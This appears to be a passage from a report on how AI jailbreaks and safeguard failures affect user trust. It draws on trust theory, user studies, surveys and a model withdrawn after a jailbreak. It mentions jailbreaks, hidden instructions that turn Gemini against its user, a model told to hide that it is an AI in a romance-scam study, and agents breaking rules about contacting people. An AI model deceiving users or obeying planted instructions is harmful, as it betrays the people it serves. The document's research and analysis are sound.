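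These conditions are sensible, but they favour people whose employers can meet them. A university with a safety office and a contract can apply, while a student, an independent researcher or a small clinic may have the same need but no institution to vouch for them. Access can also depend on nationality. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only a set of American organisations could use it, though the company said it was working with the government to include more American and international partners.

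Even people who qualify for access have to apply for it, and they use the same restricted product as everyone else while they wait. Patients and hobbyists have no profession to verify, so only a classifier that makes fewer mistakes would help them.

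## How safeguard failures affect trust

Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude will never try to jailbreak it, but they may hear that someone else has. Whether they should then trust the assistant less depends on what they trust it to do. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something important and accepts that they may be unable to monitor or control that party.

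On this definition, people can use something without trusting it, as an employee may do every day with an AI tool that a manager insists on. Trust also requires more than predictability. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Everyone can predict the reaction, so nobody wants to bring bad news. An assistant that refuses every biology question is just as predictable, but that gives a biologist no more reason to rely on it.

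Mayer and colleagues divide a party's trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that person accepts). They were writing about people at work, but Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to machines and called trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system too much, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill workers made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Trust can also be specific to one function, so a user can sensibly trust Gemini to summarise a novel but not to manage their email.

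Researchers sometimes use "trust" to mean trustworthiness. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) defines trust as the share of test runs in which an assistant broke no rules. When the rule was to contact other people only if asked, three models scored 45%, 65% and 68%, and an assistant with extra software and guardrails scored 93%. The user in these tests was simulated, so the scores measure how the assistants behaved, not how people felt about them.

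### How a jailbreak can affect people who never attempt one

A jailbreak can help someone else do harm, for example by running a scam. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants exchanged messages with a human and with a language model instructed to hide that it was an AI. Both followed the script of a romance scam. Participants trusted the model more (*p* = 0.007), and 46% complied with its request, a significantly higher share than complied with the human's. The study shows that a language model can be persuasive in a scam. It does not show that scammers need a jailbreak, or that their victims trust their own assistants less afterwards.

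An outsider can also make an assistant act against its user's interests, as the tests of hidden instructions in Gemini showed. The experiment closest to measuring trust in this situation is *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025). The researchers told 15 people they would be testing a new cybersecurity chatbot, then gave them advice on subjects such as passwords and antivirus software from a good chatbot and a bad one. The bad one stood in for an assistant compromised by an attacker. Fifteen people are too few to reliably estimate how often users would notice bad advice.

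News reports of jailbreaks could plausibly lower trust among people who have never seen an assistant fail, since Lee and See include reputation and gossip among the things that shape trust in a machine. But researchers don't seem to have published any experiment measuring people's trust in an assistant after showing them a jailbreak or a news story about one.

Finally, a jailbreak can make people lose access to the service. This is the best-documented of the four effects, because the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 affected everyone who used it.

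### Business customers and the Fable 5 outage

While Fable was still offline, the law firm Steptoe wrote in a newsletter that the outage was a continuity problem for businesses, since a team that had built its work around one model had lost it without warning and for an unknown length of time. Steptoe advised businesses not to let anything critical depend on a single tool or model. It also said global firms might have to decide which staff could use which tools by citizenship, because the order had restricted access by foreign nationals.

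This is one firm's advice, and it can't show how many customers lost trust or changed suppliers. But it illustrates a kind of trust that depends little on the quality of Claude's answers. A customer could consider Fable the best model available and the jailbreak trivial, and still decide not to depend on Fable. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, a firm that keeps a second supplier is less vulnerable, so it needs less trust in Claude to keep using it.

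Anthropic can't fully restore this trust by improving its safeguards, because the government decided to restrict Fable. A backup from another American company might not help either if officials had the same worry about both models.

### What people do after an assistant gives wrong answers

Experiments on how jailbreaks affect trust are missing, and the nearest substitute is experiments on ordinary mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four of these. In the first, 123 students answered 30 difficult two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The researchers used the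 fifth to measure how much the students still relied on the chatbot.

When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the rates were 38% for the chatbot that had always been right and 48% for the one that had always been wrong, a difference the researchers do not treat as real.

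Participants tended to trust the chatbot from the start and lose trust when they saw it fail, rather than gain trust as it performed well. They also trusted it more than they trusted other people. In the fourth experiment, which included feedback, chatbots persuaded participants 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers.

The results suggest that people adjust their trust when they can see a failure and learn of it promptly. A successful jailbreak usually happens in a stranger's conversation, where other users can't see it. If people can't detect that a chatbot has misled them four times in a row, they are unlikely to notice that its safeguards are weak.

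However, these experiments can't show how much trust users would lose after a jailbreak, because a wrong answer about physics is a failure of ability in the task the user cared about. If a stranger gets Claude to explain something dangerous, Claude may still be just as good at checking an honest user's spreadsheet, in which case that user would have no reason to trust its checks less. The user might reasonably put less faith in the company's promises about safety, which is closer to a question of integrity. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak would raise or lower some users' trust. In the experiment on refusals by Zheng and colleagues, participants liked full answers best even when their assigned purpose was malicious, so an assistant that is easy to jailbreak may appeal to some people.

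### Apologies, explanations and corrections

Ashktorab and Richards (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed people pairs of chatbot responses to an error and asked which they preferred. People generally preferred an apology that explained the error to a routine or empathetic one. However, they preferred an empathetic apology for biased answers and had no clear preference for invented facts. The experiment did not measure whether people would rely on the chatbot again after an apology.

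In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) measured trust after a correction. In their study, 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants then got a correction from Drew itself, a web page or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry. All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally well, but they affected Drew's reputation differently. The table gives the average ratings of Drew on a scale from 1 to 7.

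| Source of the correction | Trustworthiness | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Drew itself | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The differences in trustworthiness are about 0.6 standard deviations (*d* = 0.61 and 0.64), which researchers usually call a medium effect. Judging from the statistics, this analysis covered 102 of the 120 participants.

Sen and Lee found that people trusted Drew more when it corrected itself than when someone else corrected it. They also conclude that self-correction avoided any damage to Drew's credibility, but their design can't establish this, because they asked about trust only at the end and had no group in which Drew made no mistake. In an earlier study they cite, people rated assistants that corrected themselves as more capable than assistants that made no errors. If that result is general, admitting a mistake can make people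 trust an assistant more than they should.

Trust is harder to repair when failures continue. *When Robots Say No* (2025) summarises research in which robots let people down several times, and no apology, denial, promise or explanation brought trust back to its original level. The repeated failures may have left too little time for trust to recover. Sen and Lee mention another robot study, however, in which showing people that the system had improved raised their trust above its starting point.

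Trust is hard to repair by fixing one jailbreak at a time. OpenAI can show that it has blocked a particular jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute found new ones in every round of testing on GPT-5.6. Someone following the news could see this as the same promise being broken repeatedly, even if each jailbreak took more work than the last.

### Surveys of trust and use

Use of AI assistants is growing fast, which suggests that fear of misuse is not driving people away. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center. It found that 49% used chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, although the wording of the question had changed. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and about six in ten lacked confidence that American companies would develop and use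 AI responsibly.

Other surveys also find widespread use alongside concern. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025, and that 22% of users had felt manipulated by one. The 65% figure is hard to reconcile with Pew's 49% three months earlier, so the trend within each survey is more reliable than the level. Navigator Research, which also advises on political messaging, found in *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) that concern about AI and its specific harms was high among Americans, but that many used it regularly, including for questions about health and budgeting.

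The pattern is international. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The New Times reports that 66% used AI regularly and 66% relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Much of this reliance is therefore not trust as Mayer and colleagues define it. People may use AI because it is convenient or their employer expects it, or they may not think about the risk.

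People who trust AI more use it more. In a November 2025 poll of 1,090 American adults, described in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 80% of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other. That may be right, but a single poll can't show how much each affects the other, and both could depend on something else, such as education.

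Pew found that adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots (66%) and also the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over). In NORC's poll, however, daily users were the most optimistic about society. Both findings can be true if young people are more pessimistic overall but, within each age group, the most frequent users are more optimistic.

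None of these figures measures concern about jailbreaks separately. Pew came closest when it asked people who never use chatbots for their reasons (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don't people use chatbots?*). Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, worries about personal information for 54% and distrust of the chatbots' accuracy for 45%. Misuse by other people wasn't among the five reasons Pew offered. The surveys rule out people in general abandoning AI, but some may have stopped using an assistant, or never started, because they thought its safeguards were weak.

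### Whether disclosure lowers trust

AI companies publish system cards that report their models' weaknesses, pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, and allow external testing of their products. FAR.AI and others rank the results. Users therefore learn about problems they would otherwise not have heard of, so a company might reasonably fear that openness will drive customers away.

Sen and Lee's experiment gives this fear some support. People trusted Drew less when an outside source exposed its mistake, even though the correction was accurate and helped them. The Fable 5 outage gives companies a stronger reason to worry, because a report of one jailbreak led to the loss of the whole product. If a report can do that, companies and the researchers who work with them have an incentive to keep quiet about jailbreaks.

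Lower trust can be an improvement. If people rely on AI without checking it, some of them probably trust it too much, and accurate bad news would bring their trust closer to how reliable the assistant is. Jones and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, since their participants could tell a reliable chatbot from an unreliable one only after learning the right answers. Outside testing could give users similar feedback about safeguards, which they cannot check themselves. But the participants got feedback within minutes about a question they had just discussed, whereas a system card gives technical results for a model that the company may replace within months. Neither experiment tested whether reading a system card changes users' trust.

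How much a disclosure should change a user's mind depends on its detail. Suppose a user thinks an assistant's safeguards are equally likely to be strong or weak, and that skilled testers eventually jailbreak every weak system and 95% of strong ones. After news of a jailbreak, the chance that the safeguards are weak is:

1 / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

The news has told the user almost nothing. Now suppose the report adds that the jailbreak took less than an hour, and that this happens with 60% of weak systems but only 5% of strong ones. The chance that the safeguards are weak is then:

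0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 92%

These numbers are invented, but the UK institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A headline that someone has jailbroken an assistant is therefore a poor reason to trust it less than its competitors. How much time, money and skill the jailbreak took is a much better basis for comparing them.

Incomplete disclosure can also mislead people about which company to trust. Someone who read OpenAI's account of the institute's jailbreaks might decide that Gemini was safer than ChatGPT. FAR.AI's ranking would correct that impression, because the same fixed attacks often worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro but never worked reliably on GPT-5.6 Sol. Without such comparisons, a company that publishes its failures can look worse than one that doesn't search for its own.

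Companies set the terms of their own system cards and bug bounties, a weakness that outside tests avoid. OpenAI chooses what goes into its system cards, and Anthropic wrote the rules of its bounties. Still, Anthropic reported that four entrants had beaten its public challenge, which was evidence against its own product. It also reported that they needed six or seven days, which was more informative than a claim that nobody had succeeded.

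If Sen and Lee's result applies to companies, users will be most reassured when a company reports its own failures, but the most reliable evidence often comes from people the company doesn't control. The GAO investigators, for example, tested the assistants without warning. Even reliable government testing may not reassure everyone, since 67% of Americans in the Pew survey had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.
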